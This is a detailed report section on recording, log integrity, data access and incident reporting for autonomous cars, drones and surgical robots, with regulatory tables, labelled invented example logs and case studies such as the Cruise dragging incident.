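SORA scores the danger to people on the ground separately from the danger of a collision in the air. CSIS wants the FAA to do the same, since the FAA's proposal ties the detection of other aircraft partly to population density. SORA still has part of this problem because its starting class for air risk is higher over towns than over countryside, but an operator can correct that with evidence.

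The air risk class also determines how well the company must detect other aircraft. In class b, its system should detect about half of the traffic that could come into conflict with the drone, and in class c about 90%. If a person has to order the avoiding manoeuvre, the drone should begin it within five seconds of the command in class b and three seconds in class c. These limits don't include the time the pilot takes to notice the aircraft and decide what to do.

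Levels III and IV both require competency-based training in theory and practice, with a written syllabus. The company must set the crew's working and rest hours and train crew members to coordinate with each other. It must test its emergency procedures in flight, and an independent body must check those procedures. At level IV, outsiders also check the company's competence repeatedly, and EASA verifies the drone's design. The assessment also has a containment step, in which the company shows that a faulty drone would not stray into a more crowded neighbouring area.

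SORA does not specify how many drones one person may supervise. EU law normally requires the operator to designate a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous flight, the operator must instead allocate the pilot's tasks among its staff and systems, and the authority can ask for evidence that the arrangement works.

### AI in the cockpit

Airline crews already supervise a lot of automation, but conventional autopilots follow rules that engineers can inspect. EASA has proposed a separate scale for systems based on machine learning:

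| Level | What the AI does | The crew's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Suggests a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks as the crew directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the crew supervises | Partial; the crew can override any action |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when it needs one | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

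Suppose a passenger falls ill and the aircraft has to divert. A Level 1A system would list the weather at nearby airports, and a 1B system would recommend one of them. At 2A, the crew would choose the airport and the system would set up the route. At 2B, the system could choose the airport and start the turn, with the crew watching.

EASA proposed draft specifications for Levels 1 and 2 in November 2025 and left Level 3 for later. Crews would need to understand what the system was doing, in as much detail as they had time to use. A pilot choosing an airport has time to read about runway length and fuel, but a pilot avoiding another aircraft needs a single clear instruction. The system would have to show when it was outside the conditions it was trained for. Crews would need training in its limits and a way to override it.

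A flight coordinator's job under Part 108 would be closer to 3A than to anything EASA has so far proposed for a cockpit, because the coordinator would often act only after an alert. Regulators are far more cautious about aircraft with people on board, because a failure can have much worse consequences. They can therefore accept one person for 30 parcel drones and still refuse to let one pilot fly an airliner. Research for EASA, published in 2025, could not show that having one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other rested would be as safe as having two at the controls. The pilot at the controls might collapse or fall asleep, and the other would need time to wake up properly. Two pilots also catch each other's mistakes.

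### Military drones

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, including armed drones. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop for each strike. A commander might exercise that judgement earlier, by deciding what kind of target a weapon may attack, in which area and for how long. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some types, such as certain defences that an operator supervises. Civil duties are meant to keep aircraft from hurting anyone, and a regulator outside the company can ground the fleet, whereas the directive governs deliberate harm and the department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgement is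 appropriate.

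## Deciding what to record and keeping it intact

A driver, surgeon or flight coordinator can carry out every duty correctly and still be unable to prove it afterwards. Machines store plenty of data, but engineers usually choose it to help them find faults. A recorder may hold gigabytes about motor temperatures and nothing about who was steering. An organisation that wants a usable audit trail should start with the questions an investigator will ask:

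1. Who or what was in control at each moment?
2. What did the machine sense and decide?
3. What warnings or requests did it give?
4. What did the people do?
5. Which software version was running?

People often forget to record the software version. If the maker updates a robot a week after it injures someone, tests on the updated robot may not reproduce the fault.

### Road vehicles

UN rules require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the DSSAD to record 16 kinds of event, including activation, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. When the lane-keeping system switches off, the entry must show whether the user pressed the off button, steered, braked or accelerated. When the system issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, the entry must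 show the cause, such as a system failure or an undone seat belt. Each entry carries the date and time, accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software the car was running.

One entry records driver input that the car reduced or suppressed, which the car may do when the input would cause an imminent collision. Without that entry, a user who tried to swerve and got no response would appear to have done nothing.

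The lane-keeping system cannot switch on unless the recorder works. If the recorder fails on the road, the car normally has to ask the user to take over.

Regulation No. 185, which the UN forum approved in June 2026, also requires the recorder to store time series (repeated readings of the vehicle's motion and sensors) around a trigger such as a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. GlobalAutoRegs also records an April 2026 correction that makes images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 got the same correction, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that the field had been blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* mentions further changes to the recording specifications before the June vote, so makers should work from the final annex.

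Images from the last seven seconds before a crash can show most of what happened on the road, but they can miss the start of a handover. The British transport department showed the UN recorder group the alerts from a crash that the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, before a third told the driver to hold the wheel. Seven seconds of images would miss the first alert entirely. Regulation No. 157 does not require a separate entry for each stage of a warning, so makers should add these entries themselves.

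Recording also has to continue after the car stops. A recorder that switched off when the Cruise robotaxi first stopped would have missed the car dragging the pedestrian. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs raises open questions about what the DSSAD should record once a vehicle has reached a mitigated risk condition.

Cars also carry an older device, the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The European Commission sets the EU's tests for these recorders in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) and, for heavy vehicles, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024). Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a project for the British government, that these devices typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags. A car that hits a cyclist may therefore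 store no data about the collision.

The UN regulation on crash recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, also leaves out the vehicle's identity and location, the driver's details, and the date and time of the crash. An investigator could therefore learn from the crash recorder how hard the car braked, but not on which day. The DSSAD supplies the missing date and time by logging when the crash recorder triggers, so the investigator can match the two records.

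In March 2026 the UN group chose ten readings a second over two for the next version of the crash recorder, despite industry objections about the burden. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second would then produce a reading every 3 metres instead of every 15. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* schedules the change for March 2027.

### Aircraft and drones

Airliners have separate recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only two hours, then record over the oldest sound.

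In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the conversation investigators wanted. Newer recorders keep 25 hours of audio, but an operator still needs to name someone to protect the data after an incident, and should put that task on the same checklist as calling the emergency services.

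Airliner recorders must also survive an intense fire. The UN group for cars had not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage when it met in February 2026. Sending a copy off the vehicle would protect most of the data, although data from the last second or two before a crash might not arrive.

Small drones generally do not need a crash-proof recorder. In the EU's "specific" category, operators must keep records of their flights, including unusual occurrences, for at least three years. The most detailed record is usually the telemetry, the stream of position and status data that the drone sends to the control room. Investigators could tell how close Amazon's first drone got to the crane in Arizona because they had its data up to that point.

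Telemetry stops when the link fails, just when an investigator most needs it. The drone should therefore keep its own log and upload the missing part when it reconnects. The company should also record what the coordinator's screen showed and which commands the coordinator sent. Otherwise it may be able to reconstruct the flight but not explain why the coordinator failed to act.

### Operating theatres

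Surgery has no equivalent of the DSSAD. The maker of a surgical robot usually decides what the robot's logs contain and may be the only party able to read them. The hospital has the surgeon's written account of the operation, which depends on memory and may leave out a brief stop that seemed harmless.

For the bone-milling robot described earlier, a useful log would include:

- the approved plan and any change the surgeon made to it;
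- the result of each registration check;
- every press and release of the pedal;
- each alarm and stop, with its cause;
- the software version.

A hospital has the most power to negotiate access to a surgical robot's records before it buys the robot. The purchase contract should give the hospital its own copy, in a format its engineers can read, and set a deadline for the maker to supply anything else.

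Video can record events that the robot cannot sense. The camera inside the body may show tissue slipping towards a tool, and a camera in the room may show that the surgeon was talking to someone else. The OR Black Box, which the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed in Toronto, combines video with sound and the patient's vital signs. Such a system can reveal distractions that nobody thought to write down.

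From August 2028, the EU AI Act will require high-risk surgical AI to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The maker and the hospital must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not list what a surgical robot must record, so makers have a good deal of freedom, and people could learn much more from one compliant log than from another.

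### A failed takeover in ten lines

The log below is invented. It follows No. 157, with a few extra entries about the user and the warnings. The car is on a motorway, and an obstacle blocks its lane.

| Order | Time (UTC) | Entry | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11 | System activated | Software version 4.2 |
| 2 | 14:31:40 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 3 | 14:31:40 | Warning starts | Picture and sound |
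| 4 | 14:31:44 | Warning escalates | Vibration added |
| 5 | 14:31:46 | Hands on wheel | User looking down |
| 6 | 14:31:47 | Emergency manoeuvre starts | Hard braking |
| 7 | 14:31:48 | Brake pedal pressed | Lighter than the car's own braking |
| 8 | 14:31:49 | Collision detected | Front |
| 9 | 14:31:49 | System deactivated | Steering override |
| 10 | 14:31:51 | Vehicle stationary | |

The user's apparent takeover at 14:31:46 did not end automated driving. Under No. 157, a user who takes hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand ends automated driving only if the system also confirms that the user is attentive, and this user was looking down. Pressing the brake pedal did not end it either, because the user braked less hard than the car was already braking.

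The impact (entry 8) comes before the steering override (entry 9), so the automated system was in control at impact. The user may have swerved too late, or the crash may have thrown the user's arms against the wheel.

Without the "Order" column, either entry 8 or entry 9 could have come first, because they have the same time. If the deactivation came first, the user was driving at impact, perhaps for a few tenths of a second. The carmaker and the user could then give conflicting accounts that both fit the rest of the log. UNECE's text requires entries with the same timestamp to show their order, which matters in cases like this.

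Comparing clocks may not settle the question, because two devices that are each accurate to within one second can give timestamps up to two seconds apart for the same event. If another car's dashboard camera had a badly wrong clock, its video could appear to show the crash before the transition demand had escalated.

A record showing that the automated system was in control does not by itself settle who is liable, although Chen and Hynd write that it would establish that the manufacturer, or in Britain the authorised self-driving entity, is liable rather than the user. Another driver may have caused the crash, and the British user-in-charge can become responsible once the time to respond has run out. In the log, the car's request for help comes only nine seconds before impact. An investigator would need the images to find out whether the car could have detected the obstacle earlier.

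### Keeping the record intact

A log is weak evidence if someone with an interest in the outcome could have changed it. Several methods make a log harder to change or make changes easier to detect, and each protects against a different problem.

An ordinary electronic clock can drift by a second or two a day, so a car, its control room and the phone network should all set their clocks to a common source, such as satellite time. When a device corrects its clock, it should log the size of the correction. It should also number its log entries with a counter that only goes up, because a correction can make a later entry appear to come first.

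**Write-once storage** lets a device add entries but not change or erase them. A vehicle's recorder has limited memory, so it eventually has to replace its oldest entries. If there is a collision, the recorder should lock the entries from around that time until someone has copied them.

**Access control** limits who can read, copy or delete records. The engineer responsible for a robot should not be able to delete its logs, and the system should record each time anyone opens them, for auditors to check. A car's diagnostic socket also needs protection because anyone with the right tool can plug into it. The voluntary DSSAD standard from IEEE (2023), an engineers' association, covers Levels 3 to 5 and includes a method for locking this socket.

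**A hash chain** reveals alterations. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data changes the fingerprint. The device calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries up to that point.

A toy version can use arithmetic simple enough to check by hand. Entries 2, 8 and 9 from the log each become a number made of the minutes, the seconds and the entry number. The collision at 14:31:49, for example, becomes 31498. The calculation multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new number and divides by 997, and the remainder is the new fingerprint. For the first of the three entries, the previous fingerprint counts as zero.

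| Entry | Number | Original calculation | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition demand | 31402 | 7 × 0 + 31402 | 495 | 495 |
| Collision | 31498 | 7 × 495 + 31498 | 68 | 78 |
| Deactivation | 31499 | 7 × 68 + 31499 | 71 | 141 |

Suppose someone at the carmaker changes the time of the collision to 14:31:50 so that the user seems to have already taken over. Its number becomes 31508, which gives a fingerprint of 78 instead of the stored 68. If the forger replaces 68 with 78, the next fingerprint should be 141, but the log still contains 71. The forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint to make the log consistent again.

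Anyone who controls the whole log can do that. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone it does not control, such as an independent timestamping service. If that service holds 71 and the log now ends in 141, the mismatch reveals the alteration. The service needs only the fingerprint, so it learns nothing about the passengers.

A forger could defeat the toy function in minutes by finding another entry with the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

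A digital signature shows which device produced the record. The recorder signs a fingerprint of the record with a secret key held in a protected chip, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the manufacturer keeps a copy of the secret key, it can sign a forged record, so the key should never leave the chip.

These measures do not ensure that the records are accurate or complete. A hash chain preserves a wrong speed from a broken sensor, and it cannot show an event that the device never recorded, such as a collision its sensors missed. Writing a short entry every second, even when nothing happens, partly addresses this because a gap then shows that recording stopped. For an event the machine did not detect, investigators need a separate source, such as a roadside camera or a nurse's notes.

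### How much to store

In *Shaping the standard*, CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, welcomes the new UN rules but warns that excessive data recording would raise storage costs, complicate vehicles and create bottlenecks in compliance. The statement gives no figures.

A rough calculation shows that camera images need far more storage than event entries. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 two-megapixel images a second at three bytes per pixel. They produce 1.44 gigabytes a second, or about 20 gigabytes for the 14 seconds around a trigger. If compression reduces this to 1%, each trigger needs 0.2 gigabytes. 2,500 event entries of 100 bytes each need only 0.25 megabytes, so saving storage is no reason to leave out entries about who was in control.

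Images take up a lot of storage if the trigger is too sensitive. A lorry that braked hard five times a day would save about 900 clips in six months, or 180 gigabytes. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a joint paper from carmakers and suppliers, opposes using sudden deceleration as a trigger for this reason. The two groups also consider it an unreliable sign of a crash. They would rely on detected collisions, plus either an optional airbag trigger or a new independent one.

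They are right about ordinary hard braking, but a lorry can hit a cyclist without slowing much or deploying an airbag. If the automated system also fails to detect the collision, the lorry may save no record of the kind of crash that most needs explaining. A reasonable compromise is to keep speed and steering data, which takes up little storage, for every hard stop, and images for detected collisions. Remote staff and passengers should also be able to save images manually.

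Near misses raise the same problem, because they are far more common than crashes. Chen and Hynd include near misses among the safety-critical events that the data should help explain. The UN group decided in March 2026 that it first had to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety.

### Who may see the data, and for how long

The company that designs a recorder often controls the data as well. In 2019, a Tesla using the company's driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides in Florida. Her family's lawyers said Tesla had failed to produce crash data that the car had sent to the company's servers, and an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. In August 2025, a jury found the company partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Few injured people could hire an expert who knows how to extract such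 data.

UN guidance would reduce this dependence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, recorder data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the maker stores the data in the car or elsewhere. The car must also show when automated driving turned on and off, subject to data-protection limits on the timestamps.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected in February 2026 that the proposed Global Technical Regulation gave "authorized entities" access to data without defining them or specifying what legal process they needed. The criticism is fair because police, insurers, owners and injured pedestrians have different claims to the data, and if the law does not set out whose claims take priority, the carmaker will probably decide. The Alliance also worries about location data appearing on the car's screen. Someone who rents a car should not be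 able to see where the last customer went.

Robotaxis record pedestrians and others who never agreed to it. Police in San Francisco and Arizona have used warrants to obtain robotaxi footage while investigating crimes unrelated to the cars. A company can limit the harm by blurring faces in stored video and saving cabin audio only when a passenger calls for help. It should also publish how many police requests it receives.

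Operating-room video shows patients exposed and staff under stress. Staff who expect managers to search it for mistakes may speak less freely during an operation, which is dangerous. The hospital should separate safety reviews from discipline, and tell patients before surgery what it records and whether they can get a copy. In the United States, a 2005 federal law shields some safety-review material from lawsuits, but not the original medical record. The hospital therefore needs to decide, before anyone is injured, whether the video is safety-review material or part of the medical record.

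Privacy law generally favours early deletion, while injured people may need evidence years later. The periods differ widely:

| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| Airliner cockpit sound | Last 2 or 25 hours, depending on the aircraft |
| Airliner flight data | At least the last 25 hours |
| DSSAD under No. 157 | About six months' use, or 2,500 entries, as a guide |
| Logs under the EU AI Act | At least six months |
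| Drone operations, EU specific category | At least three years |
| Medical records, US hospitals in Medicare | At least five years |
| Claims under the new EU product liability rules | Up to 10 years after the product reaches the market, or 25 for some slow injuries |

Six months is too short a time to keep records of a knee replacement, because a badly cut bone may let the implant loosen years later. The hospital could keep the small event log with the patient's medical record and delete routine video after a few months. After any injury, complaint or unexplained stop, it should not delete anything connected with the event.

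### Neural systems that leave no reasons

Investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe could trace the flaw in the software because the software had logged each new label it gave Elaine Herzberg. An end-to-end system, in which a single AI model does all the driving, may have no such labels to log. Its record contains the camera images it received and the steering and braking commands it issued.

In an October 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Japan adds that these systems' behaviour can be hard to reproduce, because small differences in timing or hardware may make the same software act differently. Japan also sees advantages in them, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It proposes identifying the problems first and then considering whether such systems need their own requirements.

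More complete records can help engineers work out why a car braked, though they won't explain everything. If the company saves the exact model, its settings and the images as the model received them, engineers can rerun the scene with the pedestrian removed from the images and see whether the car still brakes. If it brakes equally hard, it was probably reacting to something else. The compressed images that satisfy a regulator may not be good enough for this test, because compression can remove the detail that affected the model's decision.

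Designers can also build in a step that people can read. In the Johns Hopkins surgical robot, one model writes instructions for a second. A log of those instructions would show whether the robot had chosen the wrong tube or had chosen correctly and moved badly, but not why the first model chose that tube. Some driving models can produce a written explanation of what they are doing, but it may not match the process that moved the car, so investigators should treat it as another output to test.

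### When a defendant withholds the record

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it risky for a manufacturer to withhold a log. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so for some years courts will treat identical robots differently depending on when the maker sold them.

An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant, usually the manufacturer, to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a file that only the manufacturer's software can open may not be enough.

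If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the injury and its connection to the defect, though the court presumes the connection if the injury is typical of that defect. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

In the failed takeover, a carmaker that had the "Order" column but did not disclose it would risk this presumption. A carmaker whose recorder never stored the order would have nothing to disclose, but it might still face the same presumption. The Directive also presumes a defect when a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and its explanatory recitals apply this to products that lack the logging functions required by law.

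The Directive also covers cases where disclosure does not help much. A court must presume the defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A person hurt by an end-to-end driving system could use this rule when the log contains only images and commands. The maker would then have to rebut the presumption, which gives it good reason to save whatever it needs to rerun the scene.

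A hospital or taxi company is not usually the defendant under these rules, because it did not make the product. It can still be sued for negligence, and may need the manufacturer's log to defend itself. The Directive's disclosure rule is for people claiming compensation for a defective product and the defendants they sue, so an operator should secure access to the log by contract.

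## Reporting incidents

A regulator can make little use of an intact log if it doesn't know that an incident has happened. A reportable occurrence is an event that a rule requires someone to report to an authority. The rules differ on which events count, who must report them and how soon.

### Deciding whether to report

The main rules do not let people delay a report until they know the cause, though people often do. A US hospital must report a serious injury if a device may have contributed to it. In the EU, a manufacturer that cannot rule out its device as a cause must report by the normal deadline for that type of event, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2024). The US order on crashes, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), goes further. Under it, a company has notice of a crash once it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or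 a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts.

The time limit for reporting an event can start before any manager hears of it. Under the FDA's rules, a hospital is considered aware of an injury when its medical staff are, and a manufacturer when any of its employees is. A sales representative who sees an injury in the operating theatre can therefore start the manufacturer's 30-day limit. Both organisations need a way to pass the news from the theatre that same day to the person who files reports.

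Organisations can also easily mistake who has to report. The crash order binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. A bus company that has not been served does not have to report under the order, although the maker of its shuttles may have to. The US device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2024) cover organisations other than hospitals, including same-day surgery centres, whether or not they are licensed.

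### Triggers and deadlines

One event can fall under several of these rules, and a report under one does not usually satisfy another.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US devices, manufacturer | Manufacturer to FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
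| US devices, hospital | Deaths to FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries to the manufacturer | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| EU devices | Manufacturer to national authority | Serious incident | 2 days for a serious public health threat; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 15 for the rest |
| US crash order, severe crashes | Named companies to NHTSA | Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user; for an ADS, also a tow-away | 5 calendar days |
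| US crash order, other ADS crashes | Named companies to NHTSA | Damage likely to exceed $1,000; or less, if the vehicle struck something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month |
| California, traffic violations | Company to the Department of Motor Vehicles | A police notice of noncompliance | Reply within 72 hours |
| California, operating data | Company to the same department | Includes system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven | Monthly or quarterly |
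| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer to approval authority | Critical and significant occurrences | No duty before the regulation takes effect, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest |
| US small drones, Part 107 | Pilot to FAA | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 damage to other property | 10 calendar days |
| US aircraft accidents, including drones | Operator to NTSB | Death or serious injury; substantial damage to an aircraft, or to a drone with an airworthiness approval | Immediately |
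| EU aviation | Staff to employer; employer to national authority | Occurrence that may pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours for each step |
| EU AI Act | AI provider to national authority | Serious incident | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The crash order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this window, a company would not have to report a crash in which the system handed over control one second before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement, even if the system did not turn on.

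Under EU device rules, a manufacturer has 10 days to report a serious deterioration in a patient's health, but 15 if it had anticipated the deterioration in its risk documents, according to Emergo by UL. The extra time makes some sense for a known complication at a known rate, but it is odd because the patient is just as badly injured. In the United States, a manufacturer must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody, which rapath's *What must be reported* describes as broader than the rule in many other places.

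The AI Act will add little to incident reporting for surgical robots. Once its high-risk duties apply to them in August 2028, makers will report injuries under device law and will report under the AI Act only breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One such breach might be planning software that works worse for one ethnic group in a way that amounts to unlawful discrimination. The AI Act's incident rule does not apply directly to cars and drones.

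A cyberattack can start another set of deadlines. The EU's cybersecurity directive requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and generally a final report within a month (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026). Many European hospitals are covered. If someone has tampered with a robot's tracking software, the early warning is therefore due the next day, long before the device report is due.

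EU operators whose drones need no certificate or declaration must report an incident only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if a crewed aircraft is involved. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers report certain failures and defects, generally within 24 hours of identifying them. The FAA's *Order 8010.2A* covers how the agency uses these "service difficulty" reports.

### New categories in California and at the UN

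California used to require test companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time automated driving was switched off. The California DMV dropped this requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report only when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. The change is probably an improvement, because the old rule penalised cautious test drivers. But the company now decides whether a takeover followed a malfunction, so an inspector should compare a sample of its unreported takeovers with the logs.

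Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance, which give the state some information that does not come from the companies. Inside Global Tech notes that companies' reports to the state overlap with their reports to NHTSA. A company can keep the two consistent by drawing both from one record of the event.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes reports of "critical and significant occurrences" for UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must report system failures as well as safety incidents (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). What counts as critical may vary between makers. According to a European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the UN's crash-recorder rules for buses and heavier lorries contain no representative threshold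 for a sudden change in speed. Makers could set their own threshold but would not have to. If buses from two makers had identical crashes, only one maker might treat the crash as critical.

The reports also have to reach the other countries where the vehicle drives. A proposal for the older lane-keeping regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would require the manufacturer to report critical incidents to the authority that granted the approval. That authority would have 14 days to upload the information, in English, to a secure database. Otherwise, a country that admitted the vehicle based on another country's approval might not learn of a fault until it caused a crash there.

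### A tracking error, hour by hour

In this invented case, a robot is milling bone for a knee replacement in an American hospital. The manufacturer's representative is in the theatre.

| Time | What happens | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 10:41 | A retractor knocks a tracking marker 4 mm out of place, and the robot gives no alarm | None yet |
| 10:43 | The cutter tears a ligament, and the surgeon releases the pedal | Both the hospital and the manufacturer are now aware of an injury |
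| 10:45 | The surgeon withdraws the cutter, touches a known point and finds the 4 mm error | The nurse writes down the reading and the time |
| 10:50 | The surgeon converts to manual instruments; a second surgeon comes to repair the ligament | The repair makes this a serious injury, because it is surgery to prevent permanent damage |
| 11:00 | An engineer copies the robot's log before anyone restarts it, and keeps the marker | The hospital preserves the evidence |
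| 13:30 | The surgeon tells the family, and later the patient, what happened | The record of this conversation should match the report |
| 15:00 | The risk manager decides that the event is reportable | The deadline still runs from 10:43 |
| 16:00 | The hospital phones the manufacturer and stops using its other robot of the same model | The call does not replace the written report |
| Monday 15 March | The hospital's report to the manufacturer is due | 10 working days |
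| Wednesday 31 March | The manufacturer's report to the FDA is due | 30 calendar days |
| Tuesday 20 April | The manufacturer finds that its software cannot detect a small shift in a marker | This is new information |
| Thursday 20 May | The manufacturer's supplementary report, the final one on this event, is due | 30 calendar days after the new information |

The hospital's annual summary to the FDA, due on 1 January 2028, must include the event too.

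New facts can bring the reporting deadlines forward. If the manufacturer's safety manager finds the same fault in three other hospitals' logs on 12 March and concludes that every robot needs an urgent fix to prevent serious harm, the company has five working days, until 19 March, to tell the FDA. If the patient dies of a complication, the hospital also has to report directly to the FDA within 10 working days of learning of the death.

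In the EU, the manufacturer would have to report the incident by 11 March, or by 16 March if it had anticipated this injury in its risk documents. If the fault posed a serious threat to public health, the deadline would be 3 March. The manufacturer can send an incomplete report first and a final one later.

The first report should keep what people saw separate from what they think caused it. Here it could state that the cutter tore a ligament at 10:43, that a check two minutes later found the tracking 4 mm out, and that the cause of the shift is unknown. It should not blame the nurse who was holding the retractor or call the event a known complication. The same people may have to correct the report in April, and adding a missing explanation is much easier than retracting a wrong one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* suggests that a tamper-evident timeline can help show what evidence an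 organisation had at each stage of reporting, which protects a hospital that reported honestly on incomplete facts.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits partly because of what it told regulators after its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit the woman as she crossed a street, and its driver fled. The Cruise car, with nobody on board, then hit her, stopped, and dragged her at up to 7.7 mph as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries.

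The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew a Cruise car had dragged a woman before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video to the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and let the officials see for themselves. Poor internet connections probably interrupted the video in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had moved again and dragged her.

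In a harsher account, the Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only footage up to the first stop. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and had received the full video on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of the description it gave journalists, and did not correct it.

Written reports should have supplied the missing information. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), then in force, required a first report within a day and an update within ten days. Both of Cruise's reports described the collision but omitted the dragging.

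On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It gave the safety of the cars as one reason and Cruise's misrepresentation of their safety as another. The penalties came later:

- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement of $112,500 for withholding information.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports.
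- In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service. Competition and cost contributed to that decision, as well as the reports.

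Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. That conclusion is believable, but Cruise was paying the firm. Whatever the motive, showing officials a video does not amount to reporting what happened. The person filing the report should state the worst known fact in the first paragraph, and someone who was not in the meeting should check afterwards that the officials understood it.

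NHTSA has since dropped the order's one-day and ten-day deadlines, so a company in Cruise's position would now have five days to file its first report. It would have to include whatever it knew by then and update the report by the 15th of the next month if it learned anything materially new for certain fields, including the narrative. The narrative is one of three items a company may claim as confidential, so the public might see only that the car had struck a pedestrian, while NHTSA would also read that it had dragged someone.

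### What surgical reports can show

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh, Jaishankar Raman and colleagues searched it for reports about surgical robots and found 10,624 from 2000 to 2013. These reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as electrical sparks and burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients. In about one event in ten, the team had to restart the robot, convert to another technique or postpone the operation.

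The researchers also had estimates of how many operations surgeons had performed, which most users of the database lack. From 2007 on, the rate was fairly steady at about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations. Reports of injuries, deaths and conversions were about twice as common per operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. Harder operations and sicker patients could explain that difference as easily as poorer performance by the robot.

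These figures are historical, and nearly all of the robots were copying a surgeon's hand movements, so the study provides little evidence about robots that cut by themselves. It did establish which failures deserved attention, and a list of recurring failures is the most reliable information such a database can provide.

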